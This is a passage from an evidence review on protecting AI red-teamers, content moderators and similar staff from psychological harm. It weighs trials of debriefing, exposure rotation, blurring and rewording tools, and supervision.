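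| Researchers in similar jobs who expect catastrophe in three years and in thirty | Short timelines |
| People with similar tasks and hours, some on permanent contracts and some on short grants | Job insecurity |
| Researchers who live among colleagues and those who work far from them | The community |

None of these is perfect. Applicants who miss a fellowship may be unhappy about the rejection, which could hide any harm the work does to those who got in. People also choose where to live, and depression may change their forecasts. Surveying the same people repeatedly would still help a great deal.

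The samples would need to be larger than Greenberg's. If a survey included 20 s-risk researchers and five of them were depressed, the true rate in the field could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. Because the field is small, several organisations would have to use the same questionnaire and pool the answers. Someone other than the staff's managers would also need to hold the data.

The AI Security Institute could find out sooner whether its staff lose sleep only to extra work or also to alarm about AI by asking them five confidential questions every week about sleep, hours and worry. Some weeks, a company will release a startling model that the institute has no part in testing, which brings alarm without extra work. In other weeks, the institute will have to test an unremarkable model in a hurry, which brings extra work without much alarm. If staff sleep worse only in the second kind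 of week, the institute needs more testers or later deadlines. If they sleep worse in the first kind too, hiring more testers won't be enough.

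## Does debriefing prevent harm?

In randomised trials, psychological debriefing has mostly failed to prevent PTSD, and in two of them the people who had it ended up worse off. Debriefing is a structured session, soon after distressing events, in which people recount what happened and how they reacted. Bringing in a counsellor to run one is an employer's natural response when a team has had a bad week. It is cheap, and people who attend usually say they are glad they did.

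### The seven stages

The best-known form of debriefing is critical incident stress debriefing. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, published it in 1983 because he thought the stress of emergency work resembled that of combat. A mental health professional and a trained colleague from the same occupation usually meet a group for one to three hours, 24 to 72 hours after the event, according to *Revisiting the debriefing debate* (2023), a meta-analysis of debriefing after trauma at work.

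Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, list seven stages. Suppose that four threat modellers have opened a folder of reports and found a recording of a massacre. Their session might go like this:

1. **Introduction.** The leaders explain the purpose and the rules.
2. **Facts.** Each analyst describes what he opened and what he saw.
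3. **Thoughts and impressions.** Each describes what went through his mind.
4. **Emotional reactions.** They talk about how they felt, then and since.
5. **Normalisation.** The leaders explain that bad sleep and intrusive images are common after such an experience.
6. **Planning for the future.** The group discusses ways of coping and where to find help.
7. **Disengagement.** The leaders take questions and close the session.

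The whole group attends a debriefing, on the assumption that anybody exposed to such an event is at risk. Putting the event into words is supposed to help people process it. An analyst who thinks he is having a breakdown may also learn that his colleagues slept badly. In Ehlers and Clark's model, frightening conclusions of that kind keep symptoms going, so correcting them early ought to help. The leaders can also notice who needs more support. Some employers also hoped debriefing would protect them from lawsuits. Rose and colleagues mention banks in Britain and Australia, and some British police forces, that made it compulsory.

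In an operational review, the team discusses what it did and what should change, and nobody has to describe their feelings. For example, the team might discuss why a folder of written reports opened with a video. Fire services call a quick review straight after an incident a "hot" debrief. In *Operational 'Hot' Debriefs for Potentially Traumatic Events*, Welch (2025) looked for research on these reviews that also considered firefighters' well-being, and found little apart from work on Mitchell's method, which Welch says is not regarded as best practice.

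An informal talk among colleagues has no stages, leader or attendance list, and anyone can change the subject. People call all three kinds of discussion "a debrief", so a manager who reads that debriefing is harmful may cancel the wrong kind.

### The trials that turned opinion against it

Rose and colleagues' Cochrane review belongs to a series of systematic reviews that strongly influence medical practice. It covers 15 trials of a single debriefing session held within a month of a traumatic event. Most of the trials were of poor quality, and most recruited people being treated at a hospital or clinic after a trauma. When the reviewers pooled the usable results, debriefed people had no less PTSD, depression or anxiety than the comparison groups. Debriefed people were also about twice as likely to drop out.

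The most alarming result came from a trial with burn patients. Thirteen months later, debriefed patients had 2.5 times the odds of PTSD compared with the other patients. If 10% of the patients who weren't debriefed had PTSD, about 22% of the debriefed patients would have it, with a plausible range of 12% to 36%.

The other worrying trial involved people hurt in road accidents. Among those who were very distressed at the start, debriefed patients were doing worse than those who weren't debriefed, both four months and three years later. Debriefing made no difference to people with little initial distress. If that pattern is real, debriefing harms the people it is meant to help. But only 61 people remained in the study after three years, and the comparison of highly distressed patients seems to have involved about 16 of them.

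In both trials, the debriefing group also happened to have more severe injuries. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* reports that after adjusting for injury severity, the harm disappeared in the burns trial and was only marginally significant in the road accident trial. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that patients who had recovered may have been less likely to stay in touch with the burns researchers, which could have exaggerated the harm. The two trials give good reason for caution, but they don't establish that debriefing causes PTSD.

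Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing of trauma victims should stop. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, goes further in its *Post-traumatic stress disorder* guideline: "Do not offer psychologically-focused debriefing for the prevention or treatment of PTSD." Its committee found no benefit for individuals or groups, and some suggestion that outcomes were worse than with no treatment. The committee adds in *Rationale and impact* that an ineffective session can count as harmful if it keeps people from something that works better. In April 2025, NICE decided to leave the guideline unchanged (NICE, 2025).

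### How could talking do harm?

*A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing* (Devilly and Annab, 2008) describes several ways debriefing might do harm. Someone who hears one frightened colleague after another may decide that the event was more dangerous than it first seemed. Numbness and avoidance in the first few days may be a healthy rest that the session interrupts. The session may also replace conversations with family and friends that could do more good. People can also pick up one another's mistakes about what happened and become sure of them.

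Debriefing may pose an additional risk to desk workers, though nobody seems to have tested this. An analyst who closed a recording after five seconds would have to listen to his colleagues describe the rest. If he pictures things vividly, he could leave the session with new images in his mind.

These explanations are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them. The trial that scored highest on one of the Cochrane reviewers' quality scales tested which part of debriefing has an effect. It assigned 236 people to a session focused on emotions, a session focused on education, or no session. Symptoms fell in all three groups with no significant differences between them, so going over one's feelings had no detectable benefit or harm on average.

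Devilly and Annab's own experiment is closer to desk work. They showed 59 students a ten-minute recording of paramedics at a fatal car crash. About half then had 40 to 50 minutes of group debriefing with a trauma psychologist, following Mitchell's stages. The rest had tea and biscuits and could talk among themselves. A month later, the groups did not differ in trauma symptoms, depression, anxiety or stress.

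The video was probably too mild to test prevention properly, since hardly anyone in either group developed symptoms. Devilly also led every debriefing himself, and he had already criticised the practice in print. But the debriefed students were no more satisfied than the tea drinkers with how the researchers had treated them, which is awkward for debriefing's supporters. The average ratings were 7.85 out of 9 for the debriefed students and 7.87 for the tea drinkers.

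Participants' satisfaction had been an important part of the case for debriefing. Regehr, in *Crisis Debriefing Groups for Emergency Responders*, notes that the early favourable reports relied on anecdotes, satisfaction surveys and the impressions of group leaders. In Devilly and Annab's study, the debriefed students also remembered a stronger wish to talk about the video than the other students did. The students had been assigned at random, so the session itself may have persuaded them that they had needed it.

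### The wrong people in the wrong form?

Defenders of debriefing object that the Cochrane trials didn't test Mitchell's method. He designed it for teams of emergency workers used to working together, but the burn patients were victims and were debriefed individually. Some sessions in the two trials that found harm lasted less than an hour, and they went through the event in detail, whereas Mitchell's method calls for a brief overview. The session leaders often lacked adequate training. *Revisiting the debriefing debate* quotes NICE's 2005 admission that no trial of the method as Mitchell conceived it had met the standards for inclusion.

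This objection is fair, and it rules out much of the evidence that debriefing harms teams at work, but it isn't evidence that debriefing helps them. That has to come from trials that test the right form of debriefing on the right people, and there are now a few.

*A group randomized trial of critical incident stress debriefing* (Adler, Litz and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest early trial, which involved American peacekeepers. According to Rose and colleagues' summary of the design, the researchers divided 1,050 soldiers from 19 platoons into 62 groups. Trained professionals debriefed 23 of the groups, 20 had a class about stress, and 19 only answered surveys. The researchers recorded the sessions to check that the leaders kept to the method. Nine months later, they had found no overall differences between the three conditions. However, the soldiers under most stress may have benefited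 slightly. *Social Support Interventions and Post‐Trauma Psychopathology in High‐Risk Professionals*, a 2026 scoping review, reports small improvements in their PTSD symptoms and aggression.

The same review reports small improvements in PTSD symptoms, sleep and depression from "Battlemind" debriefing, a version for soldiers returning from deployment. These improvements, too, were in soldiers who had been under high stress.

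In a much smaller trial by Tuckey and Scott, debriefing had no significant effect on volunteer firefighters' post-traumatic stress. Debriefed firefighters drank less than the comparison group a month afterwards, but this difference did not last, according to *Peer Support and Crisis-Focused Psychological Interventions Designed to Mitigate Post-Traumatic Stress Injuries*. They also reported a better quality of life than firefighters who took a stress management class.

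The table gives the effects on PTSD symptoms that *Revisiting the debriefing debate* lists for its five randomised trials. Effects are in standard deviations, and a minus sign means that the debriefed people had fewer symptoms. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Who took part | Effect of debriefing | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| US peacekeepers | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.10 |
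| US soldiers with high combat exposure | −0.21 | −0.39 to −0.03 |
| Chinese military rescuers | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.11 |
| Firefighters | 0.15 | −0.48 to 0.78 |
| Ugandan interviewers | 0.62 | 0.07 to 1.17 |

The pooled effect was −0.05, with a range from −0.20 to 0.10, so debriefing at work probably has little effect on PTSD symptoms on average, in either direction. Even the Battlemind effect, 0.21, is small. It means that the typical debriefed soldier was doing better than about 58% of the others, and with no effect that figure would be 50%.

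Weaker studies, which measured people before and after debriefing without a comparison group, make it look much more effective. Most people improve in the weeks after a trauma with or without help, and these studies count all of that improvement as an effect of debriefing. Their pooled effect was −1.78, which would be a very large improvement for any treatment.

Weak studies can also make debriefing look worse than it is. *Evidenced Interventions Supporting the Psychological Wellbeing of Disaster Workers* describes a study of 55 German responders to a terrorist attack, 37 of whom went to a debriefing. Four months later, those who went were more depressed than those who didn't. But nobody had measured the responders' mood before the debriefing, and the people who felt worst may have been the most eager to attend.

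Studies that followed Mitchell's stages had no better results on average than studies that didn't, which is evidence against blaming poor technique, although only three studies had anyone independent check what the leaders did. Some defenders also warn against holding the session too soon. In the Cochrane review's one trial of timing, however, employees debriefed within ten hours had far milder symptoms than those debriefed after more than 48 hours, though the difference was implausibly large. The trial had no undebriefed group, so it can't show that debriefing at either time was better than none.

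### Three debriefings or three films

The Ugandan trial matters most for AI safety staff, because its subjects were researchers. Grundlingh and colleagues worked with a team interviewing thousands of schoolchildren, along with parents and teachers, about violence. Of the 59 interviewers, 53 agreed to take part, most of them graduates in their late twenties. A volunteer drew names from a paper bag to assign 26 to debriefing and 27 to watching films.

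The debriefing group met three times after work in a hotel hall, for 90 to 120 minutes. In the first session they discussed the cases they had heard and how they had reacted. In the second they connected those cases with their own lives and past traumas, and in the third they discussed what they and their communities could do about violence. Nobody had to speak, and people could contribute anonymously on postcards. Grundlingh designed and led the sessions, and took part of their content from Mitchell's method. Meanwhile, the other participants watched light-hearted films.

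Everyone answered a 20-item questionnaire about emotional distress before the interviewing began and again when it ended. The paper describes this period as five weeks, but its dates for the two surveys are only 24 days apart. A score of 6 or more would have suggested that someone needed a proper assessment.

| | Debriefing | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Average distress before | 2.57 | 2.38 |
| Average distress after | 2.34 | 2.15 |
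| Trauma symptoms after (IES-R, cut-off 33) | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| STS after (ProQOL, cut-off 56) | 54.4 | 50.2 |

Distress, which the researchers had chosen as their main measure, fell slightly in both groups, and by the same amount. On this measure, three evenings of debriefing had the same effect as three comedies or something similar.

On the other two measures, the debriefed interviewers did worse, with significantly more trauma symptoms and more STS at the end. Grundlingh and colleagues suggest that the sessions made people more aware of their reactions, or that the film group played theirs down. Either is possible. Someone who has just spent two hours discussing the cases that stayed with her will probably report them on a questionnaire.

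There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers didn't take either measure at the start, so the groups may already have differed. Four people dropped out of the debriefing group, and the researchers filled in their missing scores with the group's average, which makes the result look more precise than it is. Without those filled-in scores, the difference in trauma symptoms was borderline significant, though the difference in STS remained significant. The two questionnaires also overlap, so their results aren't two separate findings.

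The estimated difference between the groups in how much their distress changed was zero, give or take about one point on the 20-point scale. So debriefing is unlikely to have lowered average distress by two points, but it might have lowered or raised it by half a point. The average interviewer started with only two or three symptoms, so there was very little distress to reduce. Few of the children reported severe sexual violence, and corporal punishment was so common locally that the interviewers may have found many of the stories unremarkable. Debriefing might still help people who are more distressed, even if it did nothing for these interviewers.

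The trial is even less informative about rare harm. If debriefing badly affected one person in 20, a group of 26 would have about a one-in-four chance of including nobody it had hurt. The trial also had no group that went home after work without doing either activity, so it can't show whether both activities helped or neither did.

Interviewers who felt supported by the organisation had much lower odds of ending up among the most distressed third (an odds ratio of 0.09). The researchers counted someone as supported if they agreed with at least three of five statements, such as having a colleague to talk to or an employer who cared about their well-being. The finding held after the researchers adjusted for distress at the start, and it fits what content moderators report. But 40 of the 48 people in the analysis felt supported, so the estimate depends on the eight who didn't. The plausible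 range is 0.01 to 0.69, from an enormous effect to a modest one. Here too, distress may have made the employer seem uncaring.

### Trauma Risk Management

Some organisations have replaced debriefing with a system in which colleagues monitor one another. The British armed forces use Trauma Risk Management (TRiM), which trains ordinary staff, not clinicians, to talk to a colleague after a traumatic event, assess how likely that person is to develop problems, and check on them again later. The trained staff direct anyone who isn't recovering towards professional help. TRiM differs from Mitchell's method mainly in its purpose, which is to identify who needs help rather than to cure them.

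Greenberg, Langston and colleagues (2010), in *A cluster randomized controlled trial to determine the efficacy of Trauma Risk Management*, compared Royal Navy warships that used Trauma Risk Management (TRiM) with warships that did not. Neither mental health nor stigma about psychological problems, which TRiM was supposed to reduce, differed significantly between the two groups. Ships with TRiM did somewhat better on disciplinary offences. The trial gives no sign that TRiM does harm, but it doesn't show that TRiM prevents PTSD.

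King's College London's *Peer support to overcome trauma* nevertheless calls TRiM the only evidence-based peer support programme for such situations, and lists the London Ambulance Service and the BBC among its users. Researchers at King's helped to run the trial. TRiM is "evidence-based" in the sense that it has been tested, unlike most such schemes.

### Which debriefing to hold and which to drop

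The evidence is clearest against compulsory single sessions in which individuals go back over a distressing event in detail. These sessions don't prevent PTSD and may harm the most distressed people, so an employer gains nothing by requiring them.

Voluntary group debriefing for a team that already works together is harder to judge. On average, it probably does little harm and little good, though it may slightly help people who have been through the worst. NICE still advises against it. The strongest trials involved soldiers who had shared the same deployment, whereas red-teamers have disturbing conversations regularly and no single incident to discuss. The closest trial to their situation is the Ugandan one, in which repeated sessions gave no measurable benefit and may have increased symptoms. An AI company that still wants to try group debriefing should treat it as an experiment, with a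 comparison group and symptoms measured before and after.

These trials give no reason to avoid operational reviews, or informal talk between colleagues where confidentiality rules allow it. A manager whose analysts have unexpectedly come across a recording of a massacre could hold a short review of how it got into the folder, without asking anyone to describe it. She could tell each analyst privately where to get help and let them decide whether to talk. For people with mild symptoms in the first month, NICE suggests active monitoring, with a follow-up within a month. For adults whose symptoms are already serious, it found that individual trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy works even that early. So the manager, or someone the analysts trust more, should ask each of them three or four weeks later how they are sleeping.

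## Do rotation and limits on exposure prevent harm?

Rotation and limits on exposure may well prevent some harm, but most of the evidence for them is indirect. Rotation means moving staff between distressing and ordinary tasks on a schedule. An employer can also cap the hours people spend on the worst material, add breaks, or provide tools that blur, mute or reword the material. These measures reduce exposure, whereas debriefing begins after it. People who see more disturbing material tend to have more symptoms, so reducing exposure seems an obvious remedy.

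### How often or how long?

To find out which kind of exposure matters most, the psychiatrist Anthony Feinstein and colleagues studied journalists at three international news organisations who handled often uncensored photos and videos sent in by the public. The response was unusually good for this field. The organisations supplied 144 names and 116 of those people took part, according to Journalism.co.uk's *How are journalists at risk of vicarious trauma from UGC*.

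Feinstein and colleagues report in *Witnessing images of extreme violence* (2014) that journalists who saw violent images daily had more intrusion, avoidance, arousal, depression, anxiety and physical complaints. The amount of exposure in a shift predicted only intrusion. The researchers concluded that frequency was more distressing than duration, and suggested that newsrooms try reducing how often journalists see these images.

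If they are right, an hour of violent footage every day could be worse than five hours on one day a week, and capping everyone at an hour a day would leave the main risk in place. Feinstein told Journalism.co.uk that longer shifts may desensitise people, though he and his colleagues called their study exploratory and said it needed replication. Other evidence suggests that duration does matter. In *AURA*, people who worked for longer without a break slept worse, and Journalism.co.uk's survey of 62 self-selected journalists found signs that both frequency and duration mattered.

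Feinstein also said the "overwhelming majority" of these journalists were psychologically well, so any limit on exposure would mostly affect people who weren't ill.

Hours and days may be a poor measure of exposure. *Trauma behind the algorithm*, a study of people who label violent content, distinguishes between the duration, velocity and accumulation of exposure. A weekly cap in hours would count an hour the same whether an analyst spent it on one case file or a moderator spent it on 360 images, at ten seconds each.

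Members of the public show a similar link between exposure and symptoms. After the attacks of 7 October 2023 in Israel, people who had watched more of the violent videos were more likely to have PTSD. *Social media impact and smartwatch monitoring* reports that each step up its viewing scale was associated with 26% higher odds of PTSD (plausible range 8% to 47%), after adjusting for age, sex, religiosity and socioeconomic status. But people who knew a victim, or who were already too frightened to stop checking, may have watched more.

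### Why the link doesn't show that rotation works

Even if heavily exposed people have more symptoms, moving them to lighter work might not reduce those symptoms. One problem is that exposure scores may partly measure distress. Spence and DeMarco asked content moderators how often they saw content *they found distressing*. If two moderators worked through the same queue, the one who was already sleeping badly might count more of it as distressing and so get a higher exposure score.

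Someone who sees severe material every day may also have stricter quotas, worse hours or less choice of task than a colleague who sees it once a month, and rotation wouldn't change the quotas.

Ehlers and Clark's model gives another reason to doubt that rotation prevents harm. On their account, frightening conclusions and avoidance keep symptoms going, and a worker who changes tasks takes both with her. A red-teamer who has decided that no child is safe will probably still believe it while she tests a spreadsheet assistant. A month of ordinary work might improve her sleep, which should help, but it might also let her avoid the subject without revising her conclusion. So limiting exposure from a worker's first week could work better than removing her once she is ill.

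A proper test would randomly assign whole teams to rotation or their usual schedule, then follow everyone for a year, including the people who took over the distressing tasks. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier attempts to protect moderators. It cites experiments on altering images and on what to show people during breaks, but none on rotation or capped hours. Without such results, the argument for rotation depends on how quickly harm rises with exposure.

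### Twenty hours for one person or four

Suppose an AI company needs 20 hours of severe conversations read each week. One red-teamer could read them all, or four could read for five hours each. Total exposure is the same either way. The table shows harm in invented points, scaled so that reading for 20 hours a week always does one person 20 points of harm.

| How harm rises with hours | One person, 20 hours | Each of four people, 5 hours | Total for the four |
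|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (harm = hours) | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Faster than hours (hours² ÷ 20) | 20 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Slower than hours (√(20 × hours)) | 20 | 10 | 40 |

If harm rises in proportion to hours, sharing the work spreads the harm more fairly but doesn't reduce the total. If harm rises faster than hours, sharing can remove three quarters of it. This could happen if people recover overnight from a little exposure but not from a lot. If harm rises more slowly than hours, sharing can double the total. This could happen if the first few hours do most of the damage and people then get used to the material, as Feinstein suggested they might.

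How the harm is distributed matters as well as the total. Four people with a few bad evenings each may be better than one person with PTSD, even if the total harm is the same. But sharing the work also makes it more likely that someone especially vulnerable will do some of it. If one person in ten is especially vulnerable, the chance that at least one reader is rises from 10% with a single reader to 34% with four, though each would get a much smaller dose.

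How the hours are spread could matter as much as how many there are. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, people exposed daily scored about 4.5 points higher on distress than those exposed weekly or monthly, and less frequent exposure made little further difference. Suppose exposure caused the whole gap, which is a generous assumption. The four red-teamers could split the 20 hours equally by each reading for five hours on one day a week, and none would have the extra 4.5 points. If they each read for an hour every weekday instead, all four would have them, raising the team's total from 4.5 before rotation to 18. A manager who wants to try rotation should therefore probably give people whole days free of the material.

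### What to do in a break

Breaks are easier to test than rotation, because a researcher can fit several into one session. In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) recruited 387 people with experience of content moderation to judge 200 invented social media posts, some of them racist, sexist or threatening. Everyone had a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the breaks, one group saw pictures of baby animals, another saw pictures of spectacular landscapes, and the rest saw no pictures.

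The pictures made little difference. People who had worked as moderators for longer had a stronger negative experience, and Cook and colleagues think this build-up probably cancelled most of any benefit. Because all three groups had breaks, the experiment can't show whether breaks themselves help. Half a minute also gives a red-teamer little time to recover.

Video breaks did better in *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024), in which 280 online workers reviewed videos of car crashes. Negative feelings rose significantly among workers who saw blurred or greyscale versions, and among those who received messages about the value of the work. They didn't rise significantly among those who watched pleasant videos between the crashes, or among those who saw the crashes through a cartoon filter.

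This support is weaker than it sounds, because a rise can be statistically significant in one group and narrowly miss significance in another even if the two groups hardly differ. In interviews, participants said that the pleasant videos slowed them down and the cartoon filter made them less accurate. A three-day follow-up with nine people found that the two methods might help them keep going with the task, but three weeks later they reported no significant change in their daily lives or emotions.

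### Blurring and greyscale

The best case for blurring comes from Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*. They asked online workers to label images as sexual, graphic or safe. Some saw the images unblurred, and some saw them with a fixed blur. Others began with a strong blur that they could remove with a slider, by clicking on small areas, or briefly by hovering the mouse over an area. Afterwards, the workers said whether they would feel emotionally drained by such work.

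| What people saw | Accuracy compared with clear images | Would feel emotionally drained |
|---|---|---|
| Clear images | — | 40% |
| Medium fixed blur | 11.5 points lower | 30% |
| Strong fixed blur | 26.9 points lower | 19% |
| Strong blur with a slider | 4.5 points lower | 36% |
| Strong blur, click to reveal | 1.6 points lower | 51% |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal | 0.4 points higher | 18% |

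The strong fixed blur made the work feel less draining but greatly reduced its accuracy. Hovering seemed to give people the same relief, and neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly from the results with clear images. Das and colleagues recommend hovering, which significantly reduced expected exhaustion. Repeated clicking apparently wore people out. The slider significantly increased positive feelings.

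However, none of the adjustable designs reduced negative feelings, which is the most important thing for a protective tool to do. Judging from the percentages, each group had only about 30 to 40 people. Each person spent about 15 minutes on nine images, three of them harmless, and then guessed how a whole day of such work would feel, a guess that may not be accurate.

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan report that Google's moderators tried greyscale and blurring during their ordinary work. After two weeks with normal images, 76 moderators used greyscale and 37 used blur for another two weeks. Neither tool changed negative feelings, but greyscale increased positive feelings, and the moderators using it still caught the most violent images. Blur reduced positive feelings and irritated the moderators, although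 Das and colleagues say that these moderators, too, could see the original by hovering over it.

This study is more realistic than the others because it used real moderators, but it had no group that continued with normal images for all four weeks. The material may have been easier in the last two weeks, and moderators may have reported feeling better because they knew they were trying something meant to help them.

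Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) removed much of that problem in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They randomly assigned 309 people to see normal, greyscale or blurred versions of the same 32 images, most of them disturbing. Participants then read dull science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind. Recording these memories measures trauma-like symptoms more directly than asking about mood.

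Neither version helped. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups. People who saw blurred images had 42% more intrusive memories than those who saw normal ones, with a plausible range from 6% fewer to 112% more. Blurring is therefore unlikely to have prevented many intrusions, and it may have made no difference or caused many more. People in the blurred group said they put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. That would fit Woodhams and Duran's concern about vivid imagery, although this part of the experiment can't establish the cause.

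In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% chose normal images, about half of them citing accuracy as a reason. People who chose greyscale or blur mostly believed that it had softened the images, but their mood and anxiety worsened just as much, and they found their intrusive memories more distressing. More sensitive people may have been more likely to choose a filter. Still, the result suggests that asking staff whether they like a tool is not a reliable way to judge whether it protects them.

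Accuracy seemed unaffected in both experiments, but they could hardly have detected a loss, because nearly everyone scored close to perfect, with more than 13 correct answers out of 14 in every group. Lewitzka and Takarangi had adjusted the blur beforehand until people could recognise the images, and they excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong.

They tested a fixed filter, not the hovering tool that Das and colleagues recommend. People may well benefit from control over each image rather than from the blur itself. An employer could reasonably offer adjustable blurring to staff who want it, since it seems to cost little, but it should not be a reason to give them more images.

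### Rewording, muting and Tetris

Blurring does little for a red-teamer who reads text, because the harm is in the meaning. Park and colleagues built a tool that rewords offensive phrases and hides the name of the group being attacked. The full version also lets the reader click to see the original. They tested it on 80 people who moderated 100 hateful comments for an invented news site. One group saw the original comments, one saw them with the targets hidden, one saw them reworded, and one had the full version.

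Fatigue and negative emotion did not differ between the groups. With only about 20 people in each, the study could have missed a modest benefit. In interviews, people described the tool as a buffer that gave them time to prepare. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, and people who saw reworded comments caught slightly more of the hateful ones.

But people who used the tool also rated the comments as less hateful. That could be a serious drawback in red-teaming, where rating the harm is part of the job. A tester who reads a softened version of a chatbot's reply might underestimate how dangerous the model is. Rewording seems safer for deciding which conversations need a full reading than for the final rating.

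Muting is more useful to an analyst who watches recordings. Microsoft and Facebook both released viewing controls in 2019, and Facebook's let moderators mute sound as well as blur images and video. First Draft's *New research details full impact of graphic images on newsrooms* advises journalists to turn the sound down, pause often, and leave the desk before watching the rest. The advice is sensible and fits Ehlers and Clark's idea that sensory detail gives a memory more triggers, but its effect hasn't been measured. Muting won't suit every task, because an analyst may need to know what an attacker said, though he could often read that in a transcript.

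*AURA* also suggests letting people play Tetris immediately after viewing disturbing content. In theory, fitting shapes together occupies the part of the mind that would otherwise picture the scene, so the memory becomes less vivid and returns less often. This makes most sense when there is one scene to disrupt, and a moderator who has seen several hundred images in a day has no obvious target. Ten minutes of Tetris is harmless, but a red-teamer who is ashamed of a sentence she wrote may not be picturing anything, so it would be a mistake to assume that the game will help her.

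### Two legal cases

Courts and companies have acted without waiting for better experimental evidence. In *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022), the High Court of Australia found in favour of a solicitor who had developed PTSD while working on prosecutions for sexual offences. As part of her case, she had to show that her employer should have checked on her and offered to rotate her to other work, and that she would have accepted.

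That was in doubt because she was committed to the job. A lower court had decided against her on this point, but the High Court concluded that she would have moved if her employer had dealt with the danger properly. An employer therefore can't assume that an enthusiastic worker would refuse to move. A red-teamer who says she loves her work may agree to move once someone has explained what her symptoms could turn into.

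In the other case, moderators in the United States accused Facebook of failing to protect them from psychological injury. The company settled in 2020 and agreed to provide viewing tools and counselling. A settlement can require a measure without evidence that it works. Lewitzka and Takarangi's results suggest that a company could provide a fixed blur or a greyscale button, as agreed, and still protect hardly anyone from intrusive memories. Lewitzka and Takarangi also note that moderators' access to such tools varies.

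Neither case shows how much harm rotation or viewing tools prevent. A court has to decide, with whatever evidence exists, whether a particular employer took reasonable care of a particular person.

### What rotation costs

The most obvious drawback of rotation is the loss of expertise. A red-teamer who has spent a year on child safety knows which requests a chatbot tends to refuse, which coded words abusers use, and when a reply that looks harmless is not. Her replacement has to learn all this, partly by reading the material that rotation is meant to protect people from. Suppose the specialist needs 20 hours a week for the work, while four colleagues sharing it part-time need seven hours each because they are slower. Total exposure rises from 20 hours to 28, so if harm is proportional to hours, rotation has increased total harm by 40%.

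The loss could also make the public less safe, if a tired specialist would have found a dangerous flaw that four rested newcomers miss. Overlapping the old and new testers for a few weeks could reduce this risk without keeping her in the job until she is ill. Written notes on methods could also help, and would spare newcomers from reading every old conversation.

Rotation also exposes more people to the material, and some of them may have taken their jobs because the work didn't involve abuse or mass killing. A small organisation may have nobody suitable to share the work, and the only other person who understands the attack being modelled may already be struggling.

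Some people will not want to move. Many find this work meaningful, as the UK researchers' high satisfaction scores suggest, and an analyst taken off a project may feel that his manager thinks he is weak. If staff come to see rotation as a sign that someone can't cope, they will have a reason to hide their symptoms. A schedule that applies to everyone avoids singling anyone out, but it also moves people who are healthy and good at their jobs.

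Letting staff hand individual items to a colleague is a smaller measure that avoids some of these drawbacks. An editor at Storyful, an agency that checks footage from conflict zones, told Journalism.co.uk that it was crucial to have reliable colleagues, who might take over a video that someone doesn't feel able to watch. This keeps experts in their jobs and lets them refuse the items that trouble them. It works only if people can refuse without penalty. A red-teamer who has a daily quota, or whose contract ends next month, may view the material anyway.

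Automation could reduce exposure without shifting it to a colleague, provided that the employer doesn't fill the time saved with additional severe conversations. The easiest way to reduce exposure may be to check whether anyone needs to see the item at all. If three people routinely read every severe conversation and one reading would be enough, dropping the other two readings cuts total exposure by two thirds without anyone having to change jobs.

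## Do supervision, peer support and training prevent harm?

Even when an employer limits exposure, someone still has to read the worst material, so employers offer supervision, peer support and training to help that person cope. Workers with good supervisors and supportive colleagues often have fewer symptoms, but almost no studies can show that the support is the reason. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions for remote workplace trauma* (Brooks, Guruswamy and Greenberg, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of such measures among police, social workers and others who regularly encounter traumatic material. Only one was a randomised trial, which tested resilience training and found no benefit.

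### What happens in reflective supervision

In reflective supervision, a worker meets regularly with a trained person, in protected time, to discuss how the work affects them. These meetings are separate from performance management. *Reflective Supervision and Consultation and its Impact Within Early Childhood-Serving Programs* (Huffhines, Herman and colleagues) describes three core principles. The meetings happen at predictable times, the two people work on problems together, and they slow down enough to notice the feelings the work brings up.

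Suppose a social worker has visited a family six times and has begun to dread going. Her line manager needs to know whether the visits are on schedule, her reports are filed and the child is safe. A reflective supervisor might ask when the dread began. The social worker remembers that the father shouted at her on the third visit, and realises she has kept her visits short since. They talk about what the shouting reminded her of and what it might be like for the child, and then plan the next visit.

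Therapists and nurses usually call their version clinical supervision. *Impact of clinical supervision on healthcare organisational outcomes* (Martin, Lizarondo and colleagues, 2021) describes it as protected time for guided reflection, usually with a more experienced practitioner, though some people meet in groups. It also covers skills, caseload and friction with colleagues. A social worker quoted in the British Association of Social Workers' *Reflective supervision is lacking, review finds* said it feels as though "you have shared problems with another safe pair of hands".

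Huffhines and colleagues note that a reflective supervisor typically also has administrative or clinical responsibility for the worker, and that many meetings mix the two roles. In *Long-term home visiting with vulnerable young mothers*, public health nurses said they spent supervision sessions asking about procedures and giving updates on clients, and rarely discussed how the work made them feel. One pointed out that her supervisor also wrote her performance appraisal, and thought "a sane person shouldn't be telling the supervisor some of the *struggles*". One way to avoid this conflict is to bring in somebody from outside the organisation, which Huffhines and colleagues call reflective consultation.

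### Does supervision reduce burnout and secondary traumatic stress?

Huffhines and colleagues found 28 papers on reflective supervision for people who work with young children and their families. In interviews, almost all workers said it improved their well-being. Most surveys taken at a single point in time also linked it to better well-being. For example, home visitors who had a good reflective relationship with their supervisor reported less secondary traumatic stress (STS) and burnout.

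Studies that followed people over time were much less encouraging. In one, burnout didn't change after a year of reflective groups. In another, staff in early intervention services reported more work-related stress after nine months. Child welfare workers whose groups became more open over six months ended up with more STS and burnout. Their jobs may have become harder, or talking may have made them more aware of how they felt, as Grundlingh and colleagues suggested about the debriefed interviewers in Uganda.

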